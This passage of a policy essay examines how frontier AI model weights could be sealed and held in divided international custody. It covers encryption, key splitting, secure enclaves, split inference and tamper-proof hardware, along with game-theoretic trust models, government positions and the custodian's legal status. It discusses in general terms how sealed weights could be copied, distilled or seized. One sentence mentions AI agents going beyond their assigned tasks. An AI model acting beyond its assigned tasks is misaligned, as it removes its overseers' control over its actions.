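For a compute cap, a bigger problem is who holds the shares. All nine founders are democracies, and the other eight are American allies or close partners, so the 0.006% chance of misuse in the table would be far too low. China could join later but would not receive a share. It would probably see the nine as a single holder, because they could open the weights whenever they agreed. An agreement that included China could keep the two-thirds rule only by adding holders whom China trusted, or by giving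 China a compulsory share as well.

Forethought also designed its plan for models in daily use. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The switches are necessary because the encryption does little to protect weights already running.

### Hardware that keeps control after decryption

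Ordinary key splitting divides control only until the holders combine their shares. Engineers are working on hardware that would let the holders keep some control afterwards by making the weights readable only inside particular devices.

The simplest approach is to encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them. In the scheme described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, each approved chip has its own private key and the owner encrypts the weights to match it, so someone who copies the encrypted file to another data centre can't run it. The chip also needs a protected area (a trusted execution environment, or secure enclave) that hides the decrypted weights from the rest of the computer. The report warns that the method is unlikely to survive a physical attack unless the chips are substantially hardened, since an attacker who extracts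 a chip's private key can decrypt the weights anywhere.

A small trial has shown that two parties can share control of an enclave. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the trial, which the nonprofit OpenMined ran with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic supplied a model, the institute supplied test questions about biology, and the enclave kept each side from seeing the other's material. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours. But the model was GPT-2, a small system from 2019 whose weights were already public, so nobody had reason to attack the enclave.

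Gekker and colleagues point out that today's enclaves rely on dozens of components, that compromising any one of them could expose the weights, and that the enclaves were not designed to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states. The chipmaker also usually controls the keys. For the leading AI chips that is Nvidia, an American company, so China would hardly regard the arrangement as divided custody.

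Under split inference, most of the model runs in ordinary data centres, but one essential layer stays at a site that international inspectors monitor. Every word the model produces requires a calculation there, so the inspectors know whenever anyone is using the model and can stop it. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated this as moderately feasible within one to five years. The inspectors would see only strings of numbers from the middle of the calculation. To find out what the model was doing, they could require the data centres to send them all questions and answers, then re-run a small sample to check that the results matched.

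The approach works only if nobody can replace the missing layer. An operator would be better placed to do so than the thief in Martic and colleagues' experiments, because it would see the layer's inputs and outputs. At 1,000 tokens a second, it could record more than 86 million examples a day and train a substitute on them. Split inference is therefore better suited to short, supervised openings than to continuous use.

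*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which would enclose each AI chip, or a small group of them, in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that enforces rules by checking everything going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could encrypt weights before they left the case, so that only other approved devices could read them. If someone tried to open the case, sensors would trigger the erasure of secrets stored inside, and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses in it.

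A group of states could control the rules that the processor enforces. Changing a rule would require digital signatures from a set number of them, and a chip that missed its regular update, every three months for example, would stop working. This would let the holders of a sealed model do two things that key shares alone don't allow: approve one experiment for 30 days without giving anyone a general power to use the weights, and stop it early by refusing to renew permission.

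FlexHEG is not ready. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues think that very strong physical security and the more sophisticated checks could take several years. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that the case has to let out a lot of heat and let in fast data cables. Each opening is a possible weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that a single guarantee processor is easier to protect than checks scattered across a chip, but becomes a single point of failure.

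Thiergart and colleagues say that chip designers must include the security features before they send a design for manufacture. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that older chips will keep running for years with few or no guarantees. That would seriously weaken a worldwide monitoring scheme, but it matters less for custody, because the holders would need only enough secure chips to run one model. The older chips would become dangerous if somebody got the weights out of the secure ones.

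Gekker and colleagues proposed a more radical design in July 2026. Their secure weight module would store the weights and do all the computation inside one tamper-resistant device. It would have no operating system or general-purpose software, which leaves an attacker much less to exploit. The weights would be stored in write-once memory with no path to the outside. Users could send questions and receive answers, but the device would have no command for copying the weights. They mention international verification as a possible use.

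Several parts of the module do not exist yet. Engineers would have to design a chip that can run a model but do nothing else, and set stricter standards for tamper resistance. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years to develop. If work began when they published, that part would be ready between early 2028 and mid-2030. They think the complete module is probably several years from production. They also leave open who should create and hold the keys. That question is central to divided custody, because a maker who kept a master key would have sole custody of the weights.

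Even if the module kept the weights perfectly secure, somebody could distill a copy of the model from its answers. The holders could limit this by capping the number of questions or having both rivals review each answer before it left the site.

### When the holders agree to open

Until this hardware exists, a vote to open a sealed model produces an ordinary file of readable weights, which must be stored in a data centre in some country. That country's government then needs no key shares to seize the weights, because the key holders have already decrypted them.

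Key splitting therefore stops protecting the weights once they are opened. Under the 3-of-5 rule, the chance of misuse was about 0.9% while the model stayed sealed. If the country where it runs has a 10% chance of turning hostile, the chance of misuse during an opening is at least 10%, the same as for a single holder. Repeated openings add to the risk. If each one carries an independent 2% chance that somebody copies the weights, the chance of at least one copy over five openings is nearly 10%.

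The holders can't undo a copy afterwards. Encrypting the weights again with a new key has no effect on a file that somebody has already taken, and a data centre's kill switch can't disable a drive that has left the building. Stealing the weights may not require a drive. Thiergart and colleagues would require shielded racks around computers that handle protected weights, because foreign intelligence services can pick up information from the electromagnetic signals that computers give off.

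Key shares let several states decide together whether to open a model, but once it is open, they have to trust the state where it runs. They can make an opening safer by keeping it short and guarding the site as strictly as a vault.

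## Answering sovereignty objections and distrust between rivals

Every custody arrangement requires trusting somebody. Under divided custody, opening a model means trusting the country where it runs. The U.S. government told the UN's disarmament committee in 2025 that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty", and other governments with valuable models would probably agree. Some of their objections are to the compute cap itself and would remain no matter who kept the weights. Others apply only if the weights leave the country.

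### What the cap takes away

A frontier model is a military and economic asset because it can find flaws in an enemy's software, speed up weapons research and earn money from customers around the world. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that President Trump expects AI to be "bigger than the industrial revolution". No government would store its best submarine in another country, and it may refuse to store its best model there too, since it might value the model more highly.

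Most of this loss comes from the cap, however. Once an agreement forbids anyone to run a model, nobody can use it for profit or defense, whether its drives are in California or Geneva. A government that wants to keep using its model could argue against the cap or for a higher one, but storing the weights at home would not help.

The country with the best models also gives up more than its rivals. In September 2026, Trump said that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). If every over-cap model were stored, developers in both countries would have to use models below the cap, and the American lead in finished models would disappear.

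Public weights make the exchange still more unequal. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private, so custody would cover them. Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their models, including DeepSeek-V3, and those can no longer be sealed. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from a small minority of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, in February 2026 to a majority in September. An agreement could therefore lock up America's best models while much of the world kept using China's.

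The leader would still have its chips, its engineers and their knowledge. Its rival would give up the chance to overtake it, which matters more the faster the rival is catching up. A lead can also make it easier for a country to be cautious. IFP, an American think tank, recommends extending the US lead to give the country more time and leverage to manage the risks of automated AI research. This argument supports slowing down while staying ahead, but a country that seals its best models gives up part of the lead it was relying on.

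The parties could try to even out the loss by sealing models of similar ability in pairs. But if the United States had six over-cap models and China had two, pairing would leave four American models in use, which China would hardly accept. The parties could also place tighter limits on improving public models. Neither step would remove the imbalance, which is just as large whether the weights are inspected at home or transferred.

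### What a transfer takes away as well

A transfer also removes a state's ability to reopen its model in an emergency. If an agreement collapses, a state that kept its sealed weights at home can break the seal and run the model the same day, while one that sent them abroad has to win a vote to get them back or take them by force from a foreign site.

Ukraine is an uncomfortable precedent for asking states to hand over model weights. In 1994, it agreed to send the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia, and in return Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom gave assurances that they would respect its borders. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine had given up less than it seemed, because Moscow had kept the launch codes, whereas a state that hands over a working model and its key gives up something it could have used.

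The best reply to a state that objects to giving up control of its weights is that its rivals would give up the same control, so each state is less likely to face a sudden breakout by another. The treaty could also require the custodian to return a state's weights if another party cheated, but somebody would first have to establish the cheating, and the return would take days at best. Compensation could make up for lost revenue, but it would not restore a government's access to its model during a war.

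Giving a rival a vote on whether a model can be used is even harder to accept. An American president might need China's permission to use an American model in an emergency that China had caused. A well-designed treaty would let the rival block access to a model but never compel it, and would give the United States the same power over Chinese models. This would not solve the emergency problem, and the exchange would be unequal if one side's models were much better.

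If a country keeps its weights at home under inspection, its rival gets no such vote unless the agreement adopts MIRI's rule that inspectors from both powers must sign. Even then, the host country could break the seal without the second signature.

### What inspectors learn

The fear that inspectors will steal secrets applies wherever the weights are kept. In 2026, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Officials who believe the accusation will not want Chinese inspectors questioning engineers at an American laboratory. Beijing could reasonably fear that American inspectors would pass what they saw to American intelligence services.

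Inspectors learn very little from checking a seal and far more from searching for hidden copies, which requires them to read storage records, interview staff and visit data centres. Every arrangement needs that search, so a state can't avoid it by keeping its weights at home. If it does keep them at home, inspectors will also return for years, though mostly to a locked room.

Restricting the search protects the host's secrets but makes a search that finds nothing less convincing. In the earlier example, the chance of a hidden copy was 30%. If restrictions cut the inspectors' chance of finding such a copy from 50% to 10%, a search that found nothing would leave the rival about ten percentage points less sure that no copy existed than an unrestricted search would.

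Better technology could ease this conflict by letting inspectors check a claim without seeing everything behind it. AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council in September 2025 that agreements need to be verifiable because countries may not trust each other. He called for advances in verification technology like those made for nuclear weapons (transcript in United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). IFP recommends building a fully verifiable data centre, where engineers could presumably learn how much a check reveals before a rival's inspectors carry it out.

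### States with no model to seal

Most countries have no model above the cap, but one held elsewhere could still harm them. At the same Security Council meeting, Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, called for global rules to limit the harm from "a few countries and private companies wielding such immense power". Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said that Africa had 18% of the world's population but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’* summarises both speeches. Governments without such models could fear that the United States and China would publicly seal theirs and later agree in private to reopen them.

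These countries could also lose a service they depend on. When the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two best models in June 2026, the European AI Forum, an industry group, demanded an immediate summit on Europe's technological independence in *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026). A custody agreement would withdraw models from foreign customers permanently, and probably without consulting them.

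Sealing the weights would still make these countries safer if the models were dangerous, and they would have no weights of their own to give up. An international authority could also give them votes, staff positions or shares of the key. If the weights instead stayed under inspection in the countries that hold them, countries without weights might get only a copy of the inspectors' report. So this objection, unlike the others, favours transferring the weights to an international authority.

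A vote on opening a vault would not give these countries the chips or models that many of them want more. The US government has offered them American technology instead of a vote. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, it wants to make American AI the global benchmark and help partners build "sovereign" AI on US infrastructure. Some governments may prefer that offer, although the June order showed how quickly Washington can withdraw access.

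### Trust as an assurance problem

Many of these objections would matter less if each side were confident that the other would keep its promises. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only when each side is sufficiently confident that the other is also constrained. Wagman used to chair Israel's authority on money laundering and terrorist financing, where governments also have to cooperate without much trust.

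Rivals that distrust each other face what game theorists call an assurance problem. Each side would rather they both hold back than both race, but would rather race than hold back alone. A side that expects the other to cheat will therefore race even if it wants an agreement.

A simple calculation shows how much confidence a state needs. Count having no agreement as zero. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, that being cheated costs it 40, and that the chance of being cheated is p. The expected value of joining is then

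10 × (1 − p) − 40 × p = 10 − 50p

This is positive only if p is below 20%. If early detection lets the state cut its loss to 10, the expected value becomes 10 − 20p, and the limit on p rises to 50%. In general, the limit is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

Early detection lets the state accept a higher risk of being cheated, so it can join without trusting its rival any more than before. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival has a hidden copy of the weights and will use it. The state should then join only if there is early detection. If it instead expects only half of hidden copies ever to be run, the chance of being cheated is 15%, and it should join with or without early detection.

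Detecting a violation reduces the harm to a rival state only if that state can respond. If Beijing broke the seal on a model, the news would be of limited use to Washington unless it had a response ready. One response would be to unseal a model of its own, if it had the chips to run it. The ability to reopen a model quickly therefore makes states more willing to join, even though it also makes cheating easier.

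The calculation also leaves out the state's own temptation to cheat. Suppose that secretly using its model while the rival held back would be worth 25, compared with 10 for honest restraint. Without inspection, the state would do best to cheat whatever its rival did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so reassurance alone would not be enough. If inspectors would catch it with probability d, and being caught would leave it with a loss of 10, cheating would be worth 25 − 35d on average, which is less than 10 once d exceeds about 43%. If the loss were 40, a detection probability of about 23% would be enough.

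Wagman reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. Perfect verification is impossible, so negotiators should try to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that each side is better off complying. Inspectors are also probably more likely to catch someone running a hidden copy than to find the drive that stores it.

Even a government that intends to comply might keep a hidden copy of the weights in case its rival cheats, as a dishonest government might also do. If the rival discovers the copy, it will see a violation and may start preparing to violate the agreement itself.

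### How the arrangements look from Washington and Beijing

The two governments would put different numbers into this calculation. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 to Beijing but only 5 to Washington, which would be giving up a lead. A government that keeps its sealed models at home can reopen them if the other cheats, which limits the damage. Washington would then lose 10, and Beijing, whose models are weaker, would lose 20. If its own models were out of reach, either government would lose 40.

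| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Value of mutual restraint | 5 | 10 |
| Loss if cheated, with its own models at home | 10 | 20 |
| Highest acceptable chance of cheating, with its own models at home | 33% | 33% |
| Loss if cheated, with its own models out of reach | 40 | 40 |
| Highest acceptable chance of cheating, with its own models out of reach | 11% | 20% |

A transfer therefore has to make cheating much less likely before either government would prefer it. The next table uses the total chances of forbidden use calculated earlier for the two custodians. It assumes that the custodian with a 10% risk of seizure is at home and the one with a 2% risk is abroad. It shows what each arrangement would be worth to each government, with zero again meaning no agreement.

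| Chance of a hidden copy | Washington, models at home | Washington, models abroad | Beijing, models at home | Beijing, models abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| 30% | −0.6 | −9.1 | −1.1 | −5.7 |

When hidden copies are unlikely, Beijing prefers the transfer and Washington is indifferent. But a transfer gives each state more reason to hide a copy. If that raised the chance of a hidden copy from 2% to 4%, the transfer's value to Washington would fall to 2.3, and Washington would rather keep its models at home. When hidden copies are likely, neither government should join under either arrangement, and a transfer is the much worse option.

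These numbers are guesses, and a Chinese breakthrough could reverse the two columns. They also leave out the politics of who runs each arrangement, which might matter more.

| Arrangement | Likely view in Washington | Likely view in Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| National custody under rival inspection | It keeps its lead in reserve but has to admit Chinese inspectors | It keeps its models but faces a better American stock that could reopen within a day |
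| International authority on the host's soil | Foreign guards control American property, though US police could still reach it | American police could reach the American models, so the gain in safety is small |
| International authority in a third country | Its best models leave the country for the kind of body it has rejected | Attractive if neither the staff nor the host country leans towards Washington |
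| Key split between the two rivals | China can block an emergency opening, but no third country has a say | It gains a veto over better models than its own |
| Key split among many states | Acceptable if most of the holders are allies | Unacceptable if most of the holders are American allies |

National custody and splitting the key between the two rivals look like the least bad options for both. Under either, the two powers deal directly with each other, and neither has to worry about how third countries will vote.

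### Where governments stand

The United States has repeatedly rejected international control of AI. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the country rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that AI governance has to be local.

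Trump took the same line at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, rejecting any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global structures (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). An authority that physically held American weights would have more control than most of the bodies they were rejecting.

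Washington has been more willing to deal with Beijing directly. The AI dialogue and incident channel came out of a summit later that week between Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping. The dialogue was to meet by November, but it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Both governments confirmed the channel, though the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). Yang describes the channel as, for now, an open line between US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng.

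Custody would require inspectors, technical staff and agreed procedures, and a phone line between two senior politicians provides none of these. Still, an agreement between the two powers to inspect each other's vaults would fit this bilateral approach much better than a new world body.

China speaks more warmly of international institutions. Xi said during the summit that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Two months earlier, on 16 July, China and 28 other countries had signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, and the headquarters will be in Shanghai, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. Xinhua's *Mankind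 creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South.

WAICO's stated aims are cooperation and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, and do not include inspecting laboratories or holding weights. China's support for this Shanghai-based organisation does not show that it would send its own models abroad or let American inspectors into its companies. Washington would be very unlikely to accept WAICO as a custodian, for much the same reasons that Beijing would distrust one run by American allies.

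On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries joined the European Commission in calling for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). They want qualified outside experts to have enough access to assess the risks, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign.

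None of the demands Stanciuc lists involves transferring weights. A government can want experts to test a model at its developer's offices and still refuse to let the model leave the country. A body that verified compliance might inspect sealed weights but would not have to store them. Some signatories would probably be willing to supply inspectors or hold key shares, although Beijing would regard many of the signatories as American allies.

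The United Kingdom stayed off the list. But its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that the country would put AI at the centre of its 2027 G20 presidency and seek a single set of global safety standards, according to Borenstein and Peltz.

### What the developers have proposed

Some developers have also called for a slower pace. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to IFP. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed "pacing the frontier" at three levels. According to Wagman, the plan would begin inside the leading companies, extend to agreements among companies and governments, and finally become global, including China. Amodei also wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies.

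Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took this message to the Security Council on 23 September. Amodei asked states to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Altman called for international standards and faster reporting of incidents. ABC News noted that both men promised to slow releases if they saw a threat, and that both companies had released new models in the week since the two men first called for a slower pace.

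Google DeepMind and Anthropic also favour industry-developed safety practices alongside government oversight, according to *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026). Wagman thinks it is reasonable to ask whether companies leading a race have commercial reasons to want it to slow, but finds their concern harder to dismiss after recent incidents in which AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks.

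None of these proposals would require a developer to hand over its weights. A slower pace affects models a company has yet to build, whereas custody would take away models that already earn it money. A chief executive could therefore sincerely support a slower pace and still fight custody in court.

IFP's recommendations come closer to what a custodian would need. IFP wants the US government to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It also wants defence and intelligence agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. The methods developed there could later be used in a vault under foreign inspection, although IFP's purpose is to stop foreigners from stealing American weights.

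## Giving the custodian legal status and settling who owns the weights

A custodian has to employ guards, sign contracts and bring a claim against any government that takes its tapes. It can't do any of this until it has a legal status separate from that of its members. The treaty also has to settle who owns the weights, because ownership affects how much a developer can claim and whether a state that leaves the agreement can take its model with it.

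### Four legal forms

The parties could create a new treaty organisation, like the OPCW for chemical weapons. Its treaty could define exactly what the vault may do, but governments would have to negotiate and ratify it first. An organ of an existing organisation could start sooner because it would share its parent's immunities from the first day, but the parent's other members would also control it. An organ of the UN General Assembly would answer to 193 states, most of which have no model to seal. Under the Security Council, the United States and China could each veto a decision to close the vault, but so could Britain, France and Russia.

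Two powers that distrust large organizations could set up a joint commission. In 1991, Argentina and Brazil created an agency, ABACC, to check each other's nuclear material. The *Agreement between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* and the IAEA lists ABACC as a party in its own right, so a body with only two members can sign treaties. But such a body is unlikely to survive if one member leaves.

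A company can have treaty immunities too. The best example is the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which serves central banks. According to the BIS's *Basic Texts* (2019), it is a company limited by shares, set up under a 1930 treaty between Switzerland and six other countries. Switzerland gave it a charter with the force of law and promised not to change that charter without the other governments' agreement. The bank's statutes apply even where they conflict with a later Swiss law. The United States and China both already deal with the bank. The head of the US Federal Reserve sits on its board by right, and China signed the protocol on the bank's immunities in December 1997, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol regarding the Immunities of the Bank of International Settlements* (1936).

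| Legal form | Who can bind it | Who can sue it | Who can dissolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty organisation | Its director, within limits set by the treaty | Usually nobody in national courts, unless it waives immunity | Its members, by the majority in the treaty or by unanimous consent |
| Organ of an existing organisation | The parent's chief officer, or someone the parent authorises | Claimants have to proceed against the parent, which has its own immunity | The parent's governing body |
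| Joint commission | Commissioners from both states, acting together | Depends on its treaty; without a separate legal existence, claimants must pursue the two governments | Both states together, or in practice either one by leaving |
| Company like the BIS | Any two authorised signatories | Business partners, in ordinary courts; central banks and shareholders, before a special tribunal | Three-quarters of the votes at a general meeting |

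In 2001, the Bank for International Settlements compulsorily bought out its private shareholders for 16,000 Swiss francs a share. Some of them took the bank to a special tribunal in The Hague, which raised the price to nearly 24,000 francs in 2003. A custodian that nobody could sue elsewhere would need a similar tribunal for its disputes with developers.

Whatever legal form negotiators choose for the custodian, the treaty should provide that when it closes, the models either pass to a named successor or are deleted under supervision. Negotiators should not copy the BIS's closure rule, under which the bank's shareholders divide its reserves, because nobody should be able to divide a stock of sealed models.

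### What legal personality adds

A body has international legal personality if it can hold rights and duties under international law and bring claims to enforce them. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). In September 1948, members of a Zionist armed group murdered the UN's mediator, Folke Bernadotte, in Jerusalem. Israel had not yet joined the UN when the General Assembly asked the court whether the UN itself could claim compensation from a state responsible for harming one of its agents.

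The UN Charter did not settle the question, so the court considered what the UN was for. Its members had given it tasks that it could not perform if 58 or more foreign ministries had to act together each time, so the court concluded that they had also given it the capacity to bring claims. All the judges agreed that the UN could claim for damage to itself, including its property. They held by eleven votes to four that it could also claim for the victim. Israel paid the UN $54,628 in 1950.

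A custodian could use the same reasoning if a host state seized its tapes, since it could hardly protect them if it had to wait for all its members to protest. Writing the power into the treaty would be safer.

The number of member states also matters. The International Court of Justice reasoned that fifty states, then the vast majority of the world's countries, could create a body that even non-members had to recognise. A commission of two powers couldn't rely on that reasoning, so it would need a separate agreement with any other country it stored weights in or moved them through.

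The capacity to bring a claim does not guarantee that a court will hear it. A state has to consent before an international tribunal can judge it, and the International Court of Justice decides contested cases only between states. The treaty should therefore commit every member in advance to arbitration of the custodian's claims.

### Immunity for a file that somebody else owns

The United Nations (1946) adopted a convention on its own immunities that could be a starting point for the custodian's. Governments have often used this convention and a similar 1947 one for the UN's specialised agencies as models for new organisations, according to UIA's *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988).

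Under the 1946 convention, nobody can take the UN to court unless it waives its immunity, and even a waiver does not let a court enforce a judgment against its assets. Officials of the host country may not enter its premises without permission. Its property is immune from search, requisition, confiscation and expropriation wherever it is. Its couriers have the same protection as diplomatic couriers, and articles for its official use are exempt from national bans on imports and exports. That exemption would help in moving tapes, because an export order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 could otherwise stop them at the border.

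The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protects the property "of the United Nations", but a custodian might store weights that still belong to a developer. A government could then argue that this protection does not cover them. The convention's rule on archives is wider and covers all documents "belonging to it or held by it", but a court would have to accept that model weights are documents.

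The legal texts of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) deal with both problems. A 1936 protocol extends the bank's immunities, in peace and war, to property others entrust to it, even if another institution stores it for the bank. But the protocol covers only objects that banks would normally accept for deposit, which might not include a frontier model. A 1987 agreement with Switzerland protects "any data media" in the bank's possession, at all times and in all places. A custodian's treaty could combine these rules and state that they cover encrypted weights, keys and key shares.

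### Immunity in American courts

Immunity also depends on how national courts apply it. A 1945 law in the U.S. Code's *Privileges, exemptions, and immunities of international organizations* gives these organisations the same immunity from suit as foreign governments. At the time, almost nobody could sue a foreign government in an American court. People can now sue foreign governments over many commercial activities, and for decades it was unclear whether this change also applied to international organisations.

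Farmers and fishermen from Gujarat, India, sued the International Finance Corporation (IFC), a development bank in Washington that had lent $450 million for a coal power plant. They said the plant had polluted their land and water. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled seven to one that international organisations have only the immunity that foreign governments have today, according to the judgment published by FindLaw.

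The villagers still lost, because the trial court decided in February 2020 that the IFC was immune under the new rule too (D.C. Circuit, 2021). The appeals court agreed because the core of the complaint concerned events in India, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case again in April 2022 (SCOTUSblog, *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*). A custodian with a vault in the United States could not use the same defence, because a leak or fire there would happen on American soil. A court might well also consider the vault commercial, since private companies store data for a fee.

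*Jam* did not affect the protection a vault needs most. A separate clause of the 1945 law makes an international organisation's property immune from search and confiscation, whatever immunity foreign governments have. But the law covers only organisations that the United States takes part in and the president has designated, and the president can withhold or withdraw any of the immunities. President Reagan denied Interpol immunity from search in 1983, and President Obama granted it in 2009, both by executive order. A president who wanted the weights could remove a vault's protection under this law in the same way.

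The custodian's treaty would therefore need its own rule granting full immunity from suit, even for commercial activities. The judgment in *Jam* confirms that an organisation's founding charter can set a higher level of immunity than the 1945 law. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer warned that such a promise may have no effect in American courts until Congress passes a law to implement it. The United States did not ratify the UN's 1946 convention until 1970. Congress should pass the implementing law before the first tapes arrive, and the law should give the president no power to reduce the immunity. Congress could still remove the immunity later, because in American courts a new statute overrides an older treaty. The BIS has stronger protection in Switzerland.

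A custodian's treaty should send disputes to its own tribunal and omit the clause in the World Bank's charter that permits lawsuits. The Bank's 1944 articles, reproduced by the National Library of New Zealand, provide that "actions may be brought against the Bank" in certain courts, though not by its members. When the villagers returned to the Supreme Court, they asked, among other questions, whether a clause of this kind waives immunity, and the court did not answer.

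### Owner, trustee or depositary

The treaty has to cover ownership of both the tape that stores the weights and the numbers on it. The tape is an ordinary object, but the numbers are probably a trade secret, which is valuable information that a business takes care to keep confidential. A developer can hand over the tape without giving up the secret.

| Custodian's role | Who has title | Can it refuse to return the weights? | Main difficulty |
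|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The custodian | Yes | Somebody has to pay for the model |
| Trustee | The custodian, on behalf of named beneficiaries | Yes, if the terms of the trust forbid a return | Countries treat trusts differently |
| Depositary | The developer or its state | Usually not | The depositor can ask for the weights back |

If the weights were held as a deposit, the treaty would have to override ordinary deposit law, which would defeat the purpose of the seal by letting the depositor take them back. Under Swiss law, a depositor can reclaim its property at any time, even if it agreed to leave it for a fixed period. China's Civil Code also lets depositors collect their property whenever they like.

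A custodian can receive instructions that a depositor gave under coercion. In March 1939, days after German troops occupied Prague, the Czechoslovak national bank ordered the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) to transfer about 23 tonnes of gold to an account for Germany's central bank. The bank's directors had signed the order under German pressure. The BIS carried it out because the signatures were genuine and the account holder was entitled to move its gold.

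A trustee has more freedom to refuse later instructions from whoever supplied the property, because it must follow the terms of the trust. Those terms could name all the member states as beneficiaries and require the trustee to keep the weights sealed. But trusts come from English law, and China's Trust Law of 2001 does not clearly state that title passes to the trustee. Rivals might therefore sign the same document and later disagree about who owns the weights.

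Swiss law on disputed property offers a better template. When parties who dispute their rights to something deposit it with a third party, the holder may release it only if all of them consent or a court orders it. On these terms, a developer could keep title to its weights, so nobody would have to buy them, but could not retrieve them on its own. The treaty would also have to make the seal binding on anyone who later bought the developer or took over its assets in bankruptcy.

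### Compelling a developer to hand over its model

A treaty binds states, but most models above the cap belong to companies. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, so an American president would probably need a new law to collect the companies' weights. One precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made a government commission the owner of all fissionable material in the United States and promised compensation to anyone who had owned some.

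The US Constitution also requires compensation when the government takes private property, and two Supreme Court cases suggest how this would apply to weights. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government had required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop, 47% in one year, to keep prices up. The court held that physically taking goods, which would include drives and tapes, requires compensation just as taking land does. Restricting how owners use their property doesn't always require it. In 1979, the court allowed a ban on selling lawfully acquired eagle feathers without compensation, partly because the owners could keep them. A developer whose model is sealed in its own building would therefore have a much weaker claim than one whose drives are taken to a custodian in Geneva.

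*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned test data that Monsanto had given the US Environmental Protection Agency about its pesticides. The agency could use the data when it assessed rivals' products and disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that using or disclosing them could be a taking if the government had promised to keep them confidential, as the law did between 1972 and 1978. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted before or after those years.

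Storing an encrypted file discloses nothing, so a developer could claim little compensation for its trade secret while the file stayed encrypted. It could claim much more if rival inspectors read the weights, especially if Congress had promised confidentiality. Government lawyers would reply that *Monsanto*, a pesticide case, lets the state attach conditions to dangerous products. In *Horne*, the court refused to apply that reasoning to raisins because they are not dangerous, but a frontier model is more like a pesticide. The government's argument would be strongest for models trained under a licence that mentioned custody, but the over-cap models were trained before any such licence existed.

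Neither case would let a developer stop the transfer, and the courts would decide only how much the government owed. Under *Monsanto*, a company that can sue for compensation afterwards cannot use the Constitution's Takings Clause to block the government beforehand.

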